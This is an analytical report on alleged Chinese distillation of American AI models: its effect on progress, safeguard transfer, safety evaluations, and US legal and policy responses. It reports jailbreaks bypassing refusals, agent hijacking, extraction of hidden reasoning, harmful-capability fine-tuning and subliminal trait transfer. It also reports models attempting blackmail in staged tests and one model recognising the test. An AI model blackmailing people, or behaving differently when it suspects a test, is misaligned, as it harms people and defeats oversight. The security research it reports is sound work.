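Here "saving" is the factor by which distillation reduces the computing the lab needs, and "yearly growth" is the factor by which the leaders' effective computing power increases each year, through both better methods and more chips. With a threefold saving and tenfold growth, losing distillation would eventually put the lab almost six months further behind. With a twofold saving, it would be under four months. The growth rate is an assumption, but the example shows that distillation could matter a great deal without being the main source of a lab's ability.

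### The case that distillation explains much of the progress

When Anthropic first accused the Chinese labs in February, it said their apparently rapid advances depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In a later essay about what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic argued that Chinese labs have world-class talent but too little computing power, and have kept up by exploiting gaps in US chip restrictions and distilling American models.

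Computing power strongly affects how good a model is, and the Chinese labs have much less of it, so something else must have helped them stay within months of the leaders. Distillation could have helped, but so could better architectures, more efficient training methods and chips obtained abroad. Anthropic has better evidence that the labs collected Claude's outputs than of how much those outputs improved their models. It also supports restrictions on chip exports, and if Chinese progress came from copying, it would not be evidence that those restrictions had failed.

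In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reached the same conclusion in a joint report on Chinese AI models, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on extracted capabilities. Their seven-month investigation drew on classified briefings, talks with AI developers, and documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Those three companies could explain why American businesses adopt Chinese models, but they were poorly placed to know how the labs trained them.

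The most detailed public collection of figures comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In October 2026 it published a report with an online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. SCSP combined Anthropic's accusations with a chart of American and Chinese capabilities, but did not test any models for distillation.

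SCSP counts at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. SCSP labels these as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The figures were already out of date because they come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures. Anthropic's September counts for five labs add up to about 190 million exchanges.

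The chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. SCSP read approximate values from it by eye:

| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |

A later comparison gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 158.

Distillation alone does not easily explain these dates. Most of the convergence came before any campaign that Anthropic has dated, and the American lead grew again during 2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled OpenAI's models in 2024, as Microsoft's researchers suspected, but no public figures show how much. SCSP recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and writes that "convergence does not establish causation".

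The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, looked for a date when large-scale distillation might have begun. On Artificial Analysis's index, the leading Chinese labs had been improving faster than the American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain the acceleration, but scaling01 didn't consider this a particularly good way to date when it began, and listed other possible explanations. Catching up may be easier than leading, and the index contains many tasks that suit reinforcement learning. The comparison also focused on the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which may have been lucky.

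We also can't tell from K3's uneven results how much distillation helped. K3 was close to the best American models at coding and agent work, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. We'd expect that pattern if Moonshot had distilled Claude mostly for coding and tool use, but we'd expect much the same if it had spent most of its own reinforcement learning on those skills.

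### The case that it explains less

In July, K3 topped one of Arena's coding leaderboards, where people compare models' answers. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, then told The Information that Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models". He said K3 was the first model to challenge the idea that they were "just distilling American intelligence".

K3's ranking is good evidence that Moonshot can do more than make a weaker copy of another company's model. But it doesn't show how Moonshot trained K3, and a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus models. Angelopoulos was also speaking before Anthropic published its much larger count for Moonshot.

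Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, denied the accusations in an interview with Chinese state media in July, according to Egypt Independent. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, says K3 borrowed something from American models, but that this doesn't explain all of its abilities. It adds that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use in their architectures.

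Beren argues that labs mostly use a teacher's answers early in post-training, to give the student a basic ability to reason. The big gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the student is too weak to start, the lab can have it try each problem many times and fine-tune it on the successful attempts, though this uses more computing power. He points out that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any worked examples. He concludes that losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese labs much.

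R1-Zero shows that a teacher isn't necessary, at least for mathematics and programming, but it is weaker evidence of how much time and money a teacher saves. When DeepSeek tried the same approach on a smaller model, the result was far worse than a copy of that model trained on R1's answers, so the early stage can matter a lot. Beren's argument is also weaker for work that a program can't check, such as legal advice or a financial report, where a stronger model is useful as a grader.

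The size of the campaigns doesn't match the quality of the models either. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot between May and July, yet when Moonshot released K3, it was clearly ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. If distillation were the main source of progress, we might expect the labs that distilled the most to have the best models. But the comparison is rough, because the labs also differ in computing power and skill, and a weaker lab may distill more because it has further to catch up.

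DeepSeek attributes its progress to better data and practice tasks, and Moonshot attributes its own to more post-training compute. Both explanations are compatible with distillation. Labs allegedly used Claude to write practice tasks, among other jobs, and DeepSeek's paper doesn't rule out using an outside model for this. More compute for reinforcement learning would help a model whether or not it had first been trained on another model's outputs.

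The evidence suggests that distillation helped the labs develop coding and agent skills sooner and more cheaply, but they had to be good at pretraining and reinforcement learning to benefit as much as they did.

### Does the gap widen when labs lose access?

If distillation were decisive, Chinese models should fall further behind when their developers lose access to American teacher models. The usual baseline is Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Using the same index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 4.5 to 5.5 months behind in July 2026.

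By the second half of 2024, OpenAI had blocked API traffic from China and hidden o1's reasoning, but the American lead didn't widen. It was at its smallest on SCSP's chart in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese labs couldn't progress without OpenAI's reasoning traces.

The test was imperfect because the labs could still use proxy services and other companies' models. Google's Gemini showed users its reasoning until Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of models' favourite words and phrases that seemed to show DeepSeek switching from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Its writer was unsure how much weight to give this, since similar evidence has led people to suspect that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

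The stronger defences of autumn 2026 have the same limitation. K3.1 Pro did well even though Moonshot released it after Anthropic had tightened its protections. But if the October report is right, Moonshot was training on Astra, so it never lost access to a leading American model.

By late November there were signs of a slowdown. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries the Reuters report on Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.5. It adds that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, though that forecast is about chips rather than distillation. Zhipu was still improving its existing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times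 as large.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the Chinese labs could fall as much as nine months behind. That would be only two months above Epoch AI's average and well within the range since 2023. Ahmed named both export controls and the crackdown on distillation as causes, but their effects will be hard to separate because both tightened in the same week of November.

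Distillation is only one of the ways Chinese labs benefit from American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) calls its influence "plausibly significant", but also lists smuggled chips, purchased practice environments, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and help from American models in everyday work. A lab that could no longer distill American models might still benefit from all of these.

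Any effect of losing access would take months to appear, because a lab keeps the replies it has already collected and can reuse them for its next model. The gap between American and Chinese labs could also widen because the American labs sped up, even if the Chinese labs kept the same pace.

The gap in each skill would be more informative than the overall gap. A chip shortage should slow progress in almost everything, while losing access to a teacher model should hurt more in work such as report writing, where a lab needs a strong model to grade the answers, than in mathematics or code that comes with tests. If Chinese models fell behind mainly in work like report writing, that would be good evidence that distillation had mattered. Benchmark scores for both kinds of work already exist. But researchers would also need to know when each lab lost access and how much it had been collecting, and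 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published weekly counts for each lab.

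## Do models trained this way keep the original's safeguards?

Distilling a model can pass on some of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but not the filters and account checks that its owner runs separately. AI companies call all of these safeguards, so the claim that safeguards don't transfer is obviously true of filters and account checks but open to doubt for refusals.

A refusal is text that the model itself writes. In post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining to help with, say, a chemical attack, which changes its weights so that it tends to refuse. Another model trained on enough of these refusals will learn to refuse too. But a lab distilling a model has little reason to collect them. It wants answers about coding and data analysis, where Claude or Astra seldom needs to refuse, and it would normally discard a reply that doesn't answer the question.

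A filter is a separate system that checks requests and replies, and can block them whatever the model would have written. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that Anthropic separately handles requests to Claude Fable 5 that its classifiers label as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. A student model can't copy such a filter from its teacher's replies, because the filter isn't part of the model that writes them.

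The filter still affects what the student learns, because the student can't imitate answers that the filter blocked. Anthropic reported that when Zhipu gave up trying to collect Fable's hacking skills, its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Account checks control who can use a model. Anthropic can require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of access from China, Russia or Iran. It also argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. These checks work only while a company runs the model as a service, so they don't apply to someone who downloads K3.1 Pro's weights and can use it without an account.

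### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. In September it wrote, without qualification, that the safeguards "do not transfer". That must be true of filters and account checks. An experiment could test whether it is true of refusals, but Anthropic published none. In October Anthropic wrote that distilled models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". This claim is easier to defend because it covers only what developers have done and leaves open whether they could have done better.

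In September, Anthropic said its own research had found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributed this to the student model picking up the teacher's general reasoning, which is useful in almost any subject. Anthropic didn't name the student model or give the number of exchanges, the tests or the scores. It also didn't say whether the student would have improved as much by training on something else.

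The closest published evidence comes from Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, several of whom work at Anthropic. They collected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 5,000 harmless chemistry questions and fine-tuned open models on them. They then tested the students on eight tasks related to chemical weapons, and measured how much of the gap between student and teacher the training had closed:

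gap recovered = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

The teacher's score is what Claude scored after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. If a student scored 1 before training and 1.8 after, and the teacher scored 3, the student would have recovered 40% of the gap between its original score and the teacher's. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, recovered about 39%. Stronger teachers and more training data increased the gain. Training directly on harmful material produced an even larger gain, so Claude's safeguards did reduce the danger.

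These results support only part of Anthropic's claim, which is more believable for cybersecurity than for biology. Kaunismaa and colleagues found much smaller gains from training on general science or engineering than from training on ordinary chemistry, which is close to the chemistry of weapons. The two Chinese labs mostly collected coding, data analysis and agent work, which is far from biology but close to hacking. OpenAI's student models, trained partly on defensive security work, could exploit some software flaws.

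The 39% is also a share of a score, not of the ability to make a weapon. An AI model graded the answers, and its preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time. But when the researchers added mistakes to good answers, the grader lowered the score for only about half of them, even though a single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure.

The experiment can't show whether refusals survive distillation, because the researchers started with versions of the open models that no longer refused anything.

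### Can a teacher pass on traits through unrelated data?

A student model might inherit some of its teacher's caution from ordinary answers about code, without seeing a single refusal. Research on "subliminal learning" makes this more plausible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, though the sequences contained no reference to cats.

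Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, and they offered a mathematical reason. Suppose both start with identical parameters. The teacher acquires a trait through a small change in its parameters, Δ_T. The student then takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data at all, which changes its parameters by Δ_S. In that case:

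Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's trait, or at least doesn't push it away. The proof fails if the models start from different parameters, because the same change can then affect each model quite differently.

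Researchers have reproduced the effect in small open models from Alibaba and Google. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. If that is right, a lab that trains all the weights should see less of the effect. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's API. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether that training used LoRA.

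DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrain their own base models, so subliminal learning probably transferred very little from Astra or Claude, whether caution or hidden flaws. It is a more realistic concern when a lab distills one version of its own model into another.

Zhong's experiment on model identity suggested that a recognisable style can still carry traits between companies' models. A student model might pick up its teacher's careful tone in the same way, but that wouldn't mean it reliably refuses dangerous requests.

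### How the two labs' models did in safety tests

Soon after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, the safety research group FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers used a short attack that needed no changes from one request to the next. Moonshot had clearly trained the model to refuse, but people could bypass the refusals with little effort.

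Tests of the earlier Kimi K3 show how much a filter can change the result. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model through Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on another company's servers, which had none.

| Result | Moonshot's service | Open weights, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or blocked harmless requests | 70% | 4.0% |
| Refused or blocked unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
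| Attempted blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

The filter made Moonshot's service look very cautious, but it also blocked most of the harmless requests. Without it, K3 still refused most unsafe requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The numbers may be unreliable, because Agarwal worked alone and gave different refusal figures in the appendix. K3's reasoning was also on in the first setup and off in the second, so the filter may not account for the whole difference in blackmail attempts.

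DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted blackmail in 98% of runs, compared with 13% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. K3 may look better on this test than it should, because it wrote that the situation was a test in all 100 of its transcripts that Agarwal read. V4 Pro did so in about 1% of runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked K3 to write exploits and to attack a simulated company network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. K3 performed well below the best American models, but the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison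 doesn't show how the American models would respond to an ordinary customer.

FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, with results much like those for K3.1 Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the DeepSeek model refused every direct request for help with attacks, but that three ways of bypassing its safeguards succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. One was a public attack written for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The researchers used DeepSeek's own API, so any filter the company was running didn't stop them.

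By contrast, V4 Pro did well in Agarwal's test with a fixed set of adversarial prompts. It scored 0.032, compared with 0.048 for K3 and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lower is safer). A model can evidently resist a standard list of attacks and still fail almost completely against an attack that researchers choose for it, so the FAR.AI results are the better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

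V4 Pro's results may not apply to V4.1-Flash 1017, which has a new architecture and went through its own post-training. CAISI found that earlier DeepSeek models were more vulnerable than leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that government testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". The official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

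### Is distillation to blame for weak safeguards?

These tests show that the models' safeguards are weak, but not that distillation made them weak. After distilling a model, a developer can train it to refuse some requests, as both labs have evidently done in some form, and can add a filter to its own service.

Moonshot also tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than K3. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, but if they are right, Moonshot chose to give up some dangerous ability.

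Safeguards also vary widely among American companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably breaking four leading closed models differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried, with no general bypass found below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. The effort a company puts into safeguards seems to matter a great deal, even among companies not accused of distilling a rival's model.

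Tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. The model still helped write exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the developers also differ in their base models, budgets and aims.

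Releasing the weights weakens safeguards wherever the training data came from. Someone who runs a model privately can leave out the filter and train the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't withdraw or fix copies that people have already downloaded. CAISI noted that such users can get around an open model's safeguards however well it resists hostile prompts.

OpenAI faced this problem with its own open model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes researchers fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible. The fine-tuned model was more capable, especially in biology, but on average remained less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model. An open model as capable as Astra would pose a greater risk than gpt-oss, even if its developer had never used Astra's output.

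Anthropic's concern is still partly valid, because distillation can give a lab with weak safeguards a powerful model sooner than it could have built one alone. The harm would then come from the time gained, which is unknown. To test whether distillation also weakens safeguards, researchers could train one copy of a base model on Astra's answers and another only through practice. They could then give both the same safety training and compare how hard their safeguards are to bypass. OpenAI and Anthropic have the models to run this experiment but have published no such comparison.

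## Is it against the law, and how have governments and companies responded?

If DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on Astra, they almost certainly broke OpenAI's terms, but it's much less clear that they broke US law. No US statute specifically bans distillation. Copyright probably gives OpenAI little protection, while trade-secret and computer-fraud claims would depend on how the labs got access and what they took. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued either lab, so the best guides are older cases about web scraping, stolen designs and machine-made art.

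### Contract

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Training Kimi K3.1 Pro or V4.1-Flash 1017 on Astra's replies would fit that description. To win damages, OpenAI would have to prove that the lab had agreed to the terms and broken them, and that OpenAI lost money as a result.

OpenAI could find it difficult to prove that a lab agreed to its terms. If the lab used a proxy service, the reseller accepted the terms, perhaps under a false name, and the lab may never have seen them. OpenAI could argue that the reseller acted for the lab, or that the lab induced the reseller to break its contract, but it would need evidence of their dealings for either claim. Losses would also be hard to prove, because somebody usually paid for the replies and OpenAI would have to show that it lost customers because of distillation rather than Moonshot's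 skill at training models.

OpenAI might win in an American court and still collect no money, because Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments. China has joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges it to enforce most foreign arbitration awards, but OpenAI would again need to show that the lab had agreed to arbitrate.

American judges may also be reluctant to enforce such terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had scraped its users' posts. He held that X could not use its terms to restrict copying when copyright law gave it no right to do so. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but OpenAI could face the same argument over text that it sells but may not own. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued the same year that AI companies' restrictions on the use of their models'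 outputs were hard to enforce, largely because copyright law gives those restrictions little support.

The contract's main practical use is to justify closing accounts, which OpenAI can do without a court.

### Copyright

OpenAI could claim copyright infringement only if it owned the copyright in what the labs copied. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 when it rejected an attempt to register a picture with an AI system as its only author. No one at OpenAI writes Astra's replies, so most of them probably have no copyright that OpenAI could own. OpenAI's terms also transfer any rights it has in the output to the customer.

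Copying Astra's code or weights would raise a separate legal question, but distillation doesn't copy them. Copyright protects the way a program is written, not what it can do, so a student model that learns to fix bugs as well as Astra does not infringe copyright merely by having that ability.

American law also forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but this rule has the same weakness. It would not cover the encryption around Astra's reasoning if nobody holds copyright in that text.

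### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives OpenAI a better chance, at least for hidden reasoning. It lets a company sue if someone used "improper means" to take valuable information that the company had made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made.

OpenAI sells Astra's ordinary replies to anyone with a permitted account, so it would struggle to argue that any one of them is a trade secret, but a large collection might be different. In 2020 a federal appeals court considered the case of a company that had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a rival's website. Anyone could get a single quote free, but the court held that taking so many in this way could still be misappropriation. A lab that collected millions of Astra's replies through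 false accounts would be in a similar position, although the rival had built its database by hand, while Astra writes new text on request.

OpenAI encrypts Astra's full reasoning and withholds it from customers, so the reasoning looks much more like a trade secret. A defendant might point out that the attackers in OpenAI's own test often got past the launch safeguards. That result would probably weaken OpenAI's case but not defeat it, because the law requires only reasonable protection.

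OpenAI would then have to connect the stolen material to the finished product. A Chinese-language analysis, 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), calls this the main difficulty with trade-secret law. OpenAI could use its logs to prove which replies it sent, but a court would want to know what those replies contributed to K3.1 Pro.

US courts can still hold a Chinese company liable for stealing trade secrets. Motorola won about $765 million from the Chinese radio maker Hytera in 2020, and an appeals court later agreed that the trade-secret law could apply to Hytera's sales abroad because Hytera had marketed the products in the United States. But Motorola could show that former employees had taken thousands of its documents. OpenAI's evidence would be only a statistical resemblance between two models, unless a court forced Moonshot to hand over its training data.

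The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, but that wouldn't help much here because people get both Chinese models over the internet. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical goods and not files sent online.

### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their access. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. It held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate hadn't broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account doesn't commit computer fraud merely by training a model on Astra's replies.

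Whether the law was broken could depend on how the model was accessed. Someone who uses a stolen API key has no authorisation at all. A 2016 appeals court ruling also helps companies that ban an intruder. It held that breaking Facebook's terms was not enough for liability, but that continuing to access the site after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission was. Operators who open new accounts after each ban look more like someone who continues after permission is withdrawn.

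Getting a model to repeat its hidden reasoning is harder to classify. OpenAI says that in July the operators sent requests that the system accepted, and that the model printed text it should have withheld. A prosecutor could argue that the operators weren't allowed to access this text, and a defence lawyer could respond that they only asked a question.

China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so American prosecutors could charge a lab's employees but would be unlikely to try them. Resellers in other countries may be easier to reach. 虎嗅网's analysis also lists the difficulty of pursuing people overseas as a limit of this law. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the White House, in a memo known as NSTM-4, judged both computer-fraud and trade-secret law inadequate against large-scale extraction.

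### What the US government has done

By early December 2026, US officials had issued several warnings about distillation and members of Congress had written two bills, but the only measures with legal force concerned chips.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal effect | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | State Department cable | None outside the department; tells diplomats what to raise | Sent |
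| 15 April | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | None unless Congress passes it | Approved in committee |
| By July | White House memo NSTM-4 | Sets government policy; no penalties for labs | Issued |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | None; makes recommendations | Published |
| 22 October | AI Cyber Defense Act | None unless Congress passes it; its standards would be voluntary | Proposed |
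| 19 November | Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | Binding licence requirement | In force |
| 24 November | Seven additions to the Entity List | Binding licence requirement | In force |

The September advisory is the most detailed official accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that distillation is the core of the six labs' development strategy, that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, and that the labs broke American companies' terms of use. It advises AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

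The advisory lists the American models that each lab allegedly distilled, but the lists contain mistakes. It says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models, but even then the dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI published under a licence that lets people train on its output. These mistakes don't disprove the accusation, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as carefully checked evidence. Neither lab's list includes Astra, which had gone on sale only days before.

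### The bill against "model extraction attacks"

Two Republican members of the House introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. It would create the first US penalties written specifically for distillation. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the person does at least one of three things:

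- gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model.

If the October report is right and the labs reached Astra from China through proxy services, they would meet the definition. Officials could infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and coordination of requests, or how closely their timing matched another model's development. The timing could count against DeepSeek, which released its update 44 days after Astra, but almost any lab that updates its models every few weeks would meet the same test.

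The State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and would publish their names. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods and technology. The president could also freeze attackers' property in the United States and ban Americans from dealing with it.

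Under the bill, the Entity List vote would cover only attacks that took place after the government finished its first assessment, so it would not cover anything the labs did with Astra in September and October. The president could still freeze assets over earlier attacks.

何 reports concern that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time. The bill's wording supports this criticism. It covers any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not just companies in China or Russia, so a French startup that trained on an American model's replies could meet the definition just by breaking the model owner's terms. 何 suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would still cover most of what Anthropic and OpenAI have described.

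The same article warns that the public list could rest on AI companies' accusations that nobody else had verified, and calls for a published summary of the evidence against each name. But under the bill as introduced, the State Department could not publish a company's confidential information without that company's permission, so readers might see little more than a lab's name. There is good reason to protect details of how companies detect distillation, but an independent reviewer could examine them in private.

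The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The office expects the bill to cost about $35 million through 2031. 虎嗅网 wrote in July that the House had passed it, but seems to have confused the committee with the full chamber. Hansen was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

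The other proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. It would tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing around open models.

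### Sanctions that have not come

The administration can restrict DeepSeek without a new law, because the Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List when it considers them a threat to national security or foreign policy. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

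The additions on 24 November covered other companies for other reasons. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six Southeast Asian companies linked to Megaspeed, which has been under investigation since 2024 over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce rule of 19 November is also about chips. The Business Times explains that it targets a way for Chinese companies to use Nvidia processors without importing them.

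Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for it to buy American hardware but wouldn't do much to stop distillation. OpenAI already refuses to serve customers in China, and a proxy service that uses false names won't check whether its client is on a list. Freezing assets could do more damage to Moonshot because American customers would have to stop paying for its API, but it would also hurt those customers.

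### Does distillation undermine the chip controls?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China because training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power. A Chinese lab that can collect answers from a model trained on those chips gets some of the benefit without owning them. American exporters need a licence to ship the chips to China, but they generally don't need one to send text generated on them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes this as a loophole that lets China distill American closed models "instead of training its own".

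That wording is too strong, because the labs still need computing power to train a student model. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation reduces the amount needed several-fold, which would weaken the chip controls but not cancel them.

Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that countries such as China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind while American companies pay for the research. He said they could "distill and steal" for 5 to 10% of the cost, then spend heavily and overtake the United States if the American market falters. Harrigan gave no source for those percentages, which imply spending 10 to 20 times less. That is a much larger saving than Epoch AI estimated, though its estimate was for computing power and his was for total spending. He also assumes that the labs are staying behind on purpose, when a shortage of chips would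 also explain the lag.

Both arguments imply that Washington should restrict access to models as well as chips. The November crackdown restricted both to some extent, since OpenAI and Anthropic were tightening their defences as the Commerce rule took effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* said this combination left China's AI developers "suddenly confronting a dire future."

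### China's position

China's commerce ministry has consistently rejected the accusations. On 27 July, after American officials spoke of investigations and sanctions, it promised to take all necessary measures to protect China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). On 9 September, it responded to the joint advisory with a more specific threat to take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

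The ministry didn't say what those would be. In earlier disputes China has restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and blacklisted American companies. The threat may be one reason Washington has preferred to act on chips, although the administration had already decided in June, before either statement, to leave DeepSeek off the Entity List.

The spokesperson also called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said the accusations had no legal basis. The second claim is partly right, since American law doesn't ban distillation and the advisory's case against the labs rests mainly on breaches of private terms of use. But the ministry didn't address the alleged use of false identities and evasion of bans, which could be illegal whatever the purpose.

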